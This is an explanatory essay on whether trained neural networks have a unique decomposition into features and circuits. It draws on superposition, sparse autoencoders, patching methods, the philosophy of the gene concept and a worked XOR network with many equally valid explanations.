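# Do neural networks have one correct decomposition into features and circuits?

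## What it would mean for a network to have one correct set of parts

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and usually applies a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large language model, and nobody writes down what each one is for.

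Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network are and what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes their procedure as a cycle. They divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, test it, and revise the hypothesis or the division when the test fails. Such a division is called a decomposition, and the paper describes finding a good one as carving the network "at its joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts this among the field's core open problems. The phrase "at its joints" presupposes that a trained network has joints, and suggests that it has only one set.

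The hope for such parts owes much to an analogy in Olah (2022), *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which compares a network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its instructions and the activations as its memory. A programmer who has lost the source code can still understand the program, because its memory divides into variables that each mean something. Nobody can interpret the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Olah argues that activations must likewise break into pieces that a person can understand separately. The analogy is good up to a point, but a network, unlike an ordinary program, has no variables that someone chose beforehand.

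### From neurons to directions

The obvious candidates for parts are the neurons, layers and attention heads that the designers built in. Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. Neurons sometimes work very well as parts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular orientation. They supported this with seven kinds of evidence, including a version of the detector whose weights they set by hand, which behaved much like the original.

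The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers who discovered it could find nothing that the three have in common. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make the connections between neurons hard to interpret too. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine one by one. Attention heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

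One alternative is to look for features along directions in activation space instead of in single neurons. The activations of a layer with n neurons are a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and it need not line up with any axis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores one property along each axis. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties, even though the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Neurons can therefore be polysemantic because of the choice of coordinates.

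In some layers the coordinates are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, gives an identical model with entirely different axes. Where a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the axes can't be changed freely in this way, so there is some reason to treat them as special.

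Rotation alone would still leave at most as many perpendicular directions as there are neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions in activation space. The overlap reduces accuracy, since reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours, but the loss is small if few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of each other. A single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores both, with ReLU(h) as the estimate of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as the estimate of f₂. Both estimates are exactly right unless the two features occur together, which happens with probability p², or one input in 400 at p = 0.05. The best linear readout accounts for at most half the variance of either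 feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that behave this way. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when all five were common. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They added that it is "very unclear" how far this applies to real networks, and Sharkey and colleagues still consider it an open question whether superposition is true of large models or just a useful way to think about them.

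### What a feature is, and how a sparse autoencoder looks for one

The word "feature" has two uses. It can mean a property that a network represents, such as the presence of a cat in a picture, or the internal item that represents the property, such as a direction. Neither use has an agreed formal definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. They objected to the first because it makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat", whereas they regard "cat plus car" as a mixture of two features. That judgement already assumes that there is a fact about which items are basic and which are mixtures.

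The standard tool for finding features under superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active items of a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form. An encoder turns an activation x into a list f(x), and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

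f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x has n numbers and f(x) has m, with m usually much larger than n. W_enc is an m × n matrix of weights and W_dec an n × m matrix, while b_enc and b_dec are lists of m and n constants. The function σ, often a ReLU, keeps the entries of f(x) from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each of the m positions is a latent. Its entry in f(x) records how active it is on this input, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

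L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)) + α L_aux

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. S penalises lists with many or large entries, commonly by summing them, and λ sets the trade-off between low error and a sparse list. L_aux, weighted by α, is an optional term that some designs use to revive latents that never become active.

In many published examples, latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. But a latent is an item in the SAE's dictionary, and it may not match a feature of the network. The SAE's loss doesn't measure what the network does with its activations.

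### Canonical units, and a problem with the activation (3, 1)

Leask and colleagues give the most precise statement of the ideal of one correct decomposition. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is no rival version of the set, complete means that it leaves out nothing needed to explain the network, and atomic means that its units do not divide into smaller ones.

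These conditions are separate demands. A dictionary might be the only one to pass some test and still miss half of what the network represents. Completeness has been hard to reach in practice: when researchers replaced activations of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million latents, Sharkey and colleagues report, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Atomicity can also conflict with the loss. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for each coloured shape. A dictionary of nine latents, one of them for "blue square", needs only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the compounds. (The reverse also happens, and larger SAEs often break a broad latent into narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting.)

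Uniqueness is where the basic difficulty lies, and two neurons are enough to show it. Suppose their activations are 3 and 1, so that the layer is at the point (3, 1). One decomposition is

(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

and another is

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

Both decompositions are exact and use two parts. In the first, (1, 1) is a mixture of two features, while in the second, (1, 0) is a mixture, since it is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). If exact reconstruction is the only test, no number of activations can show which decomposition is correct, because each pair of directions can rebuild every point in the plane. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state this more generally. Applying an invertible function to the list produced by any autoencoder, then inverting it before decoding, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

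Choosing between the decompositions requires a criterion beyond the activations, and an SAE's sparsity penalty provides one. Directions are commonly fixed at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty just by lengthening them. If S is the sum of the entries, the first decomposition of (3, 1) gives S = 3 + 1 = 4 and the second gives about 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24, so the neuron axes have the lower penalty. At the point (2, 2), the axes still give 4 but the diagonals give only 2.83. Which pair has the lower penalty over a whole dataset therefore depends on which activations are common in it. Other directions can do better than both pairs. For example, a single latent pointing straight at (3, 1) gives 3.16 at that point. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, this leads to a dictionary with one latent for every data point, which explains nothing.

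One could look at the next layer instead. If a neuron there reads only the first number, (1, 0) looks like a natural part, and if it reads the sum of the two, (1, 1) does. A network can easily contain both neurons.

### Circuits and interventions

A full decomposition also describes what a network does with its features. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues used features as the components and the weights between them as the connections, but later work often builds circuits from attention heads or whole layers. To show that a circuit matters, researchers intervene by changing some activations while the network runs and observing the output.

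Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. Patching replaces the component's activation with the one it takes on another input, which the experimenter chooses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and measures how far the answer moves towards "Paris". Components that process the landmark will move the answer. Components that respond only to the text being in English will not, because both prompts are in English. To find those components, the experimenter can patch from an Italian version of the prompt.

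Resampling replaces a component's activation with one it takes on other inputs of the same kind, usually many times, and averages the effects. Mean ablation averages the activation first. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) groups the two together because both remove only the information that varies across the inputs and leave the constant part in place, while *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses the difference, which can be large. Suppose a component's activation is −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the rest, and the next step takes its absolute value, so the output is always 1. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0 and the output drops to 0, which makes the component look essential. Resampling sets the activation to −1 or +1, so the output stays at 1 and the component looks irrelevant.

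The direction of patching also affects which components show up in the circuit. Suppose a behaviour depends on a component C that is active only when A and B both are. Putting a disrupted value of any one of the three into a normal run breaks the behaviour, so all three show up. Putting normal values into a disrupted run, one component at a time, restores the behaviour only for C. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the pattern reverses when either A or B is enough by itself. They add that a circuit found this way is not guaranteed to be the smallest one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the measure of success and the reference set of inputs as choices that affect the result and that researchers often leave unstated.

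### Underdetermined, question-relative, not modular

There are at least three reasons to doubt that a network has one correct set of parts, and people often run them together.

A decomposition is underdetermined when several incompatible answers to the same question meet the same criteria. The point (3, 1) is an example as long as exact reconstruction is the only criterion. Two dictionaries that list the same directions in a different order or on a different scale count as the same answer. If only one answer meets the criteria, the decomposition is identifiable. A further criterion or a new kind of evidence may resolve underdetermination by ruling out the rival answers. Shi and colleagues review proofs that certain methods recover the true directions, given assumptions about how the activations arise, and proofs that standard SAEs do so only when the features are extremely sparse. It is mostly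 unknown whether real activations meet such assumptions. A criterion can also pick a single answer that isn't a good one. For example, "use the neuron axes" always gives a unique answer, but few people accept it because many neurons are polysemantic.

Parts are question-relative when the correct set varies with the question or intervention, but each question or intervention has only one correct set. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Patching from a version with different names identifies components that hold the names, while patching from a version that swaps John and Mary in the opening clause identifies components that depend on a name's position. The two lists may differ without either being wrong. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that a classifier can work with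 features that are still mixed together, while editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires them individually. More data would not remove this kind of plurality, which is compatible with the view that each question has one true answer. Explanatory pluralists, who hold that several explanations of one system can each be correct for its own purpose, have more reason to welcome this kind of plurality than any other.

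A network may also have no separable parts to find, whatever the question and however strict the criteria, if it is not modular. A system is modular if its parts interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another, which is a matter of degree (hence the term near-decomposability). There is some evidence that individual attention heads are not modules. When researchers ablate certain heads, others that were not doing the task take it over, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. A head and its backups might still form a module together.

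None of these claims implies another. A network could divide cleanly into two modules even if nothing settles which directions inside each module are the features. A network could also have clear features but no modules. Olah compares this to a program written as one giant function whose variables have clear meanings, and he thinks meaningful variables matter more for understanding than modules do. So when two methods return different parts for the same network, one cannot tell from the disagreement alone which claim it supports. One has to check whether the methods were used to answer the same question, and then whether some reasonable further test would rule out one of the answers.

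## The gene: a unit that depends on the experiment

Geneticists used genes to explain inheritance for decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. Between 1910 and about 1930, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group identified them by crossing fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* gives the example of a cross between red-eyed females and purple-eyed males in which all the offspring had red eyes. Each had inherited a normal copy of one gene from its mother and an altered copy from its father, and one normal copy is enough for red eyes. This explanation assumes only that a difference in the gene causes a difference in eye colour between flies that are otherwise alike. It doesn't specify how the gene affects the colour or whether it does so alone. Alfred Sturtevant, one of Morgan's students, wrote that a red eye takes at least five genes, even though a change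 in one of them can turn it white.

Breeding experiments offered a second way to pick out genes. Chromosomes come in pairs, and when an animal forms eggs or sperm, the two members of a pair can exchange segments, which geneticists call recombination. Two mutations may belong to one gene if recombination never separates them, and to two genes if it can. In 1913 Sturtevant concluded that the mutations for white eyes and for eosin eyes (another abnormal colour) were versions of the same gene, because they always seemed to stay together. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, notes that a larger sample of flies would probably have shown them separating. Geneticists who found exchanges that separated such mutations could either keep the old gene and accept that recombination happens inside it, or insist that recombination happens only between genes and split the old one in two. According to Kitcher, both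 options had supporters in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

### Benzer's three units

Seymour Benzer separated the two criteria in the 1950s. He studied rII, a region of DNA in T4, a virus that infects bacteria (a bacteriophage, or phage). His main tool was a version of the complementation test, also known as the cis-trans test, which shows whether two mutations damage the same functional unit. The test needs a cell with two copies of the region. Animal cells normally have two, but a phage has only one, so the experimenter infects a single bacterium with two strains at once.

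For two mutations, m₁ and m₂, the test goes as follows.

1. The experimenter puts both mutations on one copy and leaves the other copy intact. This is the cis arrangement. The intact copy can do the whole job, so the result is normal wherever the mutations lie.
2. The experimenter then puts m₁ on one copy and m₂ on the other, which is the trans arrangement.
3. If both mutations damage the same unit, neither copy has a working version of it, and the result is abnormal.
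4. If m₁ damages unit X and m₂ damages unit Y, the first copy still has a working Y and the second a working X. Together they supply both, so the result is normal, and the mutations are said to complement each other.

Two mutations therefore belong to the same unit if the cis and trans arrangements give different results, and to different units if they don't. Benzer called this unit a cistron. Testing many pairs sorts a collection of mutations into cistrons. For example, if mutations 1 and 2 fail to complement each other, as do 3 and 4, but every other pair complements, then the four mutations lie in two cistrons. Benzer found two cistrons in the rII region, and later work showed that they encode two polypeptides, the chains of amino acids that make up proteins.

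The test assumes that one working copy is enough, as it is with recessive mutations, and that the copies do not recombine between m₁ and m₂. Griffiths and Stotz explain in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era* (2006) that an exchange at that point can produce an intact copy from two damaged ones. This happens very rarely, but Benzer's method was sensitive enough to detect it systematically. He could therefore show that two mutations lay in the same cistron and that recombination could still separate them.

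Benzer called the other two units the recon, a segment that recombination can move only as a whole, and the muton, the smallest segment in which a mutation can occur. Both turned out to be a single nucleotide, one of the four chemical letters (A, C, G and T) that make up DNA, whereas a cistron is a long series of them. Kitcher considers it too simple to say, as a common account does, that classical geneticists had thought of the gene as all three units at once. His reason is that most of them, including Hermann Muller, who did the most extensive work on mutation, denied that a mutation changes the entire gene.

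Most biologists came to equate the gene with the cistron. Griffiths and Stotz think this could have gone differently. Richard Goldschmidt had long argued that the chromosome has no discrete genes, and Benzer's finding that mutation, recombination and function come in units of different sizes might have counted in his favour. The cistron prevailed partly because the new chemistry of DNA gave it a natural interpretation, as the series of nucleotides that a cell uses to make one product.

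Even the cistron depends on what the experimenter counts as normal. Kitcher's example is a pair of "leaky" mutations, which leave a protein altered but still partly active. Both lie in a stretch of DNA that codes for a single polypeptide. In the trans arrangement, the organism makes two abnormal versions of the polypeptide, which may still be active enough for the organism to look normal. An experimenter who judges by appearance then sees no difference between cis and trans and assigns the mutations to two cistrons. An experimenter who analyses the protein finds that the trans arrangement yields no normal version and assigns them to one cistron. Benzer avoided the problem by mapping with mutations that were not leaky. Kitcher concludes that the cis-trans test is incomplete until someone specifies the level at which "normal" applies.

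### What complicated the molecular gene

By the 1960s the gene seemed to be a well-defined stretch of DNA. A cell copies it into RNA, a process called transcription, and then reads the RNA three nucleotides at a time. Each triplet, or codon, specifies an amino acid, and the amino acids form a polypeptide. Biologists could therefore define a gene as the sequence from a start codon to a stop codon that codes for one polypeptide.

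This definition was too narrow from the beginning, because some RNA molecules function without ever being translated into a polypeptide. It was also hard to apply to animals and plants, whose cells cut long pieces, called introns, out of many transcripts and splice the remaining pieces, called exons, together. The DNA that matches the final product is then not one continuous stretch. Cells can also splice the same transcript in several ways, depending on the tissue or the stage of development, so one region of DNA yields several products.

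Genes can overlap as well. The same stretch of DNA can yield different polypeptides, depending on the nucleotide at which reading begins. Shifting THE CAT SAW by one letter gives HEC ATS AW, which is nonsense in English, but every triplet of nucleotides is a codon, so a shifted stretch of DNA can still be translated. Cells may also transcribe both strands of the same region. Griffiths and Stotz cite a survey by Kapranov and colleagues (2005) that found transcription from both strands at 60% of the places examined. Of the transcriptional events it detected, 60% involved new units outside the genes already mapped.

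The ENCODE project, a large effort to catalogue the functional elements of the human genome, added to such findings with its study of the first 1% of the genome. In response, *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein, Bruce and colleagues, 2007) proposed defining a gene as "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". A union of sets contains everything that belongs to at least one of them. Products that share some of their DNA can therefore belong to one gene, and the gene's parts need not be adjacent.

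### Three exons and two products

An invented example shows how the definitions differ. A stretch of DNA has exons A, B and C, which are 120, 60 and 90 nucleotides long. An intron of 400 nucleotides separates A from B, and one of 300 separates B from C. The cell transcribes the whole stretch, then splices the transcript either into ABC or, by leaving out B, into AC. It translates both into polypeptides.

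| What the gene is for | Matching DNA | Length in nucleotides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unspliced transcript | A, first intron, B, second intron, C | 970 |
| Product ABC | A, B and C | 270 |
| Product AC | A and C | 210 |

Exon B is part of the gene for the transcript and the gene for ABC, but not the gene for AC. The introns are part of only the gene for the transcript. These answers don't conflict, and naming the product determines which nucleotides to include. The question "which sequence is *the* gene?" has no answer here because it doesn't specify the product.

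The definition by Gerstein and colleagues gives a single gene consisting of A, B and C, the union of the sequences for the two final products. This definition is convenient for counting genes, but someone who wants to know which DNA corresponds to AC still has to say that it is A and C. Eva Neumann-Held, a philosopher of biology whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, would count genes in yet another way. She defines a gene as the whole process that produces a particular polypeptide, including molecules outside the DNA, such as those that carry out the splicing. On her definition the example contains two genes, neither of which is a stretch of DNA, and there is no gene for the transcript. (The encyclopedia objects that her definition also rules out genes for functional RNA, although she could easily revise it.)

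The result of Benzer's test depends on the product too. Suppose one mutation alters exon B and another alters exon C, without disturbing the splicing, and the experimenter arranges them in trans. The copy with the altered B makes a faulty ABC but a normal AC. The copy with the altered C makes faulty versions of both. The cell therefore has a normal AC but no normal ABC. If the trait under study depends on ABC, the trans arrangement is abnormal and the two mutations fall in the same cistron. If the trait depends on AC, the trans arrangement is as normal as the cis one, so the mutations fall in different cistrons.

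### One concept with blanks, or several concepts

The philosopher Kenneth Waters generalises the reasoning in the table. In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, a stretch of nucleotides n is a molecular gene only for a particular linear sequence l, in a product p made in a cellular context c, and only if n determines l at some stage of expression. A biologist who uses the word "gene" must therefore have a particular l, p and c in mind, but usually leaves them unstated. The word "here" similarly picks out a different place for each speaker and can still be clear each time. Waters concedes that the resulting division of DNA is "a complicated mess", but he thinks the concept is uniform and precise. The same definition covers genes for polypeptides and genes for RNA, and it explains why a geneticist can count introns as part of a gene in one sentence and exclude them in the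 next without contradiction.

A unit can depend on context and still be fully determinate once someone gives the context. This is the most useful idea in the debate for the question of whether a system has one correct set of parts. In the terms used earlier, Waters's genes are question-relative but not underdetermined. The boundaries of a gene change with the biologist's interests, but they are not a matter of taste, because a biologist who chooses to study AC cannot then choose to include exon B.

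Kitcher had reached a similar position by a different route. He argued that there are several natural ways to divide the chromosome, and that which of them is useful depends on the function of interest. He rejected both Goldschmidt's claim that no division is correct and the claim of Goldschmidt's opponents that only one is natural. The smallest functional unit is the codon. Cistrons, defined at various levels of the phenotype, are larger, and the largest units are long regions that code for many polypeptides, which jointly shape some visible trait. Kitcher saw no reason to single out one of these as the unit of function, so biologists can have "genes to suit all comers". He thought the ambiguity harmless because a biologist can always describe the DNA itself instead.

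By 1992 he was putting the point more sceptically: "a gene is whatever a competent biologist chooses to call a gene". Waters's analysis is partly a reply to such scepticism. Waters argues that the sceptics were looking for a concept that cuts DNA into genes once and for all, and when they didn't find one, they concluded that there was no coherent concept. Waters and the earlier Kitcher still disagree about whether "gene" expresses one concept with blanks or several concepts that share a word. Both would accept the table above, so this disagreement seems to me fairly small for deciding what the parts are.

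Griffiths and Stotz raise a more serious objection to Waters, about the word "determines". Waters gives DNA a special role because differences in sequence among a cell's products result from actual differences in the DNA. But ABC and AC come from the same DNA. The splicing machinery makes the difference between them, in response to signals from the rest of the cell and from outside it. Griffiths and Stotz conclude that in animals and plants the DNA rarely specifies a product's sequence by itself, and that genes are better thought of as "things an organism can do with its genome".

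The objection weakens the claim that DNA alone determines the product. It is a weaker objection to how Waters draws gene boundaries, because his definition already mentions the cellular context, and A and C are still the exons that match AC however the cell selected them. In later work, Waters himself limits the explanatory claim, saying that molecular genes leave a "vast explanatory void" about how cells regulate gene expression.

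Two other processes make the boundaries even harder to draw. Cells can splice together pieces of separate transcripts, so that a product contains the same exon twice or has its exons in a different order from the DNA. They can also edit RNA by inserting, deleting or replacing nucleotides. A biologist can still trace most of such a product back to the genome, but an inserted nucleotide has no counterpart there, even when the question is fully specified.

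### Genes that predict and genes that serve as templates

Waters's definition covers only the molecular gene, and biologists still use the older kind. Moss (2002), in *What Genes Can't Do*, distinguishes Gene-P, an instrument for predicting an organism's traits, from Gene-D, a developmental resource that specifies possible amino acid sequences. Griffiths and Stotz draw a similar line between "instrumental" and molecular genes, and argue that neither can replace the other.

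In the exon example, the two kinds of gene can be in different places. Suppose a mutation in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that regulates transcription from thousands of nucleotides away, reduces the amount of ABC and so changes some trait. A breeding experiment would locate a gene for the trait at the enhancer. The gene for ABC, in Waters's sense, would still consist of A, B and C, because the enhancer contributes no letters to the product. Griffiths and Stotz make the same point about reports of a gene for a psychiatric disorder, which can be correct even if the region contains no coding sequence, provided that something there makes a heritable difference to the disorder.

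Databases use a third notion, which Griffiths and Stotz, following Richard Burian, call the nominal gene. It gives biologists a common set of names tied to known sequences. Annotators usually record two genes when overlapping DNA yields two very different products, and one gene with two splice variants when the products are similar. Griffiths and Stotz cite Thomas Fogle's argument that no principle governs such decisions. Annotators compare a sequence with a stereotype of a gene and weigh the stereotype's features differently from case to case. Griffiths and Stotz say that in complex cases, annotations with different numbers of genes can be equally legitimate. This is underdetermination, because the annotators are answering the same question by the same standards. The history of the gene therefore contains both kinds of plurality.

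### From genes to features

Interpretability researchers have borrowed from genetics before, though for other purposes. Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) compares a polysemantic neuron to a pleiotropic gene, one with several unrelated effects. Elsewhere, the note compares genes to features or circuits. Biologists have found it fruitful to treat genes, instead of whole organisms, as the units on which natural selection acts, and Olah suggests that training might act on features in a similar way. He thinks, with low confidence, that several neurons sometimes begin to detect similar things early in training, until one does it best and the others shift to different tasks. He also describes detectors in vision networks that split into more specialised ones in larger networks, and says he has not found the right biological analogy for this. Olah calls the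 whole note speculative and warns that he might not stand by it on further thought.

These analogies treat genes as units with known boundaries, but the dispute over those boundaries is more relevant to dividing a network. Patching the Colosseum prompt from the Louvre prompt identifies different components than patching it from the Italian version, so "the circuit for this prompt" is an incomplete description, as "the gene" is for a stretch of DNA with two products. A definition modelled on Waters's would describe a circuit as the components for a behaviour, given a set of inputs, an intervention and a measure of success. Two researchers who make different choices about these can report different circuits without disagreeing about the network.

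Stating the behaviour, inputs, intervention and measure may not be enough to identify features. Naming the product usually identifies the gene because DNA and RNA are strings of discrete letters that a biologist can align. Activation space has infinitely many directions instead of discrete letters, and naming a behaviour need not rule out either of the two decompositions of (3, 1). If several incompatible decompositions still pass after the researcher has stated all four, the better comparison is with the annotators, who can agree on the DNA and its products and still count different numbers of genes.

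## A tiny XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

If a network is small enough, a researcher can list every candidate explanation of its behaviour and count how many pass a given test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are two familiar ways to build it from simpler operations:

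- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

I'll call the upper formula "the AND version" and the lower one "the OR version", after the operation that joins the two intermediate results in each.

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
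| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions give the same output on every input, so a network's behaviour alone can't show which one it uses. Finding out requires looking at the steps in between.

### A network that fits both versions

*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, gives an XOR network simple enough to check by hand. It has three hidden neurons. The activation h₁ is 1 when A is 1, h₂ is 1 when B is 1, and h₃ is 1 when both are. The output neuron computes the total h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ and returns 1 if this exceeds ½, and 0 otherwise. (The activations are only approximately 0 and 1, but the difference is negligible.)

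To find the OR version in this network, let r = h₁ − h₃ and s = h₂ − h₃. On all four inputs, r equals "A and not B" and s equals "B and not A". The total is r + s, which exceeds ½ if at least one of them is 1, so the output neuron computes "r or s".

The AND version uses p = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which equals "A or B", and q = 1 − h₃, which equals "not (A and B)". The same total equals p + q − 1, which exceeds ½ only if p and q are both 1, so the output neuron computes "p and q".

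As with the activation (3, 1), both ways of reading the hidden layer are exact.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues sort mechanistic interpretability methods into two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, which they call "where-then-what", the researcher looks for a circuit that produces the behaviour by itself and then interprets it. The circuit has to pass a test of circuit error, which measures how far its outputs depart from the full network's and is zero for a perfect circuit.

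The interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in the circuit and translates the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. To be valid, it must be a consistent mapping, which means the translated activations agree with the gates on every input. For example, if a neuron's gate is "and" and both neurons that feed it translate to 1, its activation must also translate to 1.

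In the algorithm-first strategy, or "what-then-where", the experimenter starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that could represent its variables. An alignment map specifies which activations represent which variable. The experimenter tests this alignment with an interchange intervention, taking a variable's value from a run on one input and inserting it into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network.

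The OR version can be tested like this in the three-neuron network.

1. The experimenter runs the network on A = 1, B = 0. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 0), so r is 1.
2. The experimenter then runs it on A = 0, B = 1. The hidden activations are (0, 1, 0), so r is 0 and s is 1.
3. In this second run, the experimenter changes r to 1, leaving s and h₃ as they were. The hidden activations become (1, 1, 0).
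4. The algorithm now has r = 1 and s = 1, so it predicts the output "1 or 1", which is 1. The network's total is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so its output is also 1, and the two agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests on which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The OR version scores 100% here because the total is r + s for any values the experimenter inserts.

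The AND version also scores 100%. If the experimenter takes p = 0 from the input (0, 0) and inserts it into a run on (1, 1), where q is 0, the algorithm predicts 0. The network's total is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so it also outputs 0. The algorithm and the network agree on every other swap of p or q too. Interchange interventions are a much stronger test than input-output behaviour, because they can produce activations that no ordinary input does, such as (1, 1, 0), but in this network they don't distinguish between the two algorithms.

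### What the full search found

Méloux and colleagues trained their example network rather than setting its weights by hand. They found 85 circuits with zero error, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. The algorithm-first search started from only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which reach an IIA of 100% with no unnecessary neurons.

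The explanation was therefore not unique at any stage. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit had many interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with the network, and a single algorithm aligned with several parts of it.

Larger networks had far more explanations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 on one count and from 8 to 3,700 on another. Training a network on up to four Boolean functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues also report that multiple explanations remained after longer training and with added noise. Searching a whole network of ordinary size takes too much computation, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

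*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small Boolean networks, likewise found that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. It also found that simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits. This fits the result for several functions, since a network that has to compute more has less spare capacity for duplicate circuits.

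Méloux and colleagues keep the network, behaviour, inputs and tests fixed, so the different explanations don't come from leaving part of the question unstated. That was the case with the gene with two products, where having more than one answer was harmless because the biologist only had to name the product. If we ask which algorithm this network uses to compute XOR, and both "the AND version" and "the OR version" pass the tests, those tests don't determine the answer.

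### How many of the explanations differ in substance

The count of 45,500 is a poor guide to the number of rival theories, partly because it treats gates as different even when they differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, the output neuron of the hand-built network reads three values that are each 0 or 1, which allows eight combinations, but the network's four possible inputs produce only 000, 010, 100 and 111. A consistent mapping has to give the right output for these four and can assign anything to the rest, so 2⁴ = 16 different gates pass.

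These sixteen gates differ only on combinations of hidden neuron values that never occur, so they are hardly sixteen different accounts of how the network computes XOR. An experimenter can also find out which gate is right by setting the hidden neurons to those combinations. The output is 1 for 110 and 0 for 001, 011 and 101.

Many of the published interpretations seem to be of this kind. Another network has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one of its circuits, and many differ only on gate inputs that never occur. The algorithm-first search found four formulas that aligned with that network, and they look like rewritings of one idea. Elsewhere the averages are about 107,000 interpretations and 10 mappings. This gap probably arises partly because interchange interventions create combinations that ordinary inputs do not, and partly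 because the algorithm-first search covers only the algorithms it starts with.

The 85 circuits need a different correction. A perfect circuit can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and two circuits can both do that without contradicting each other. They conflict only if each is claimed to be *the* circuit that the network uses. Researchers often write about circuits this way, but circuit error doesn't test whether a circuit is the one the network uses.

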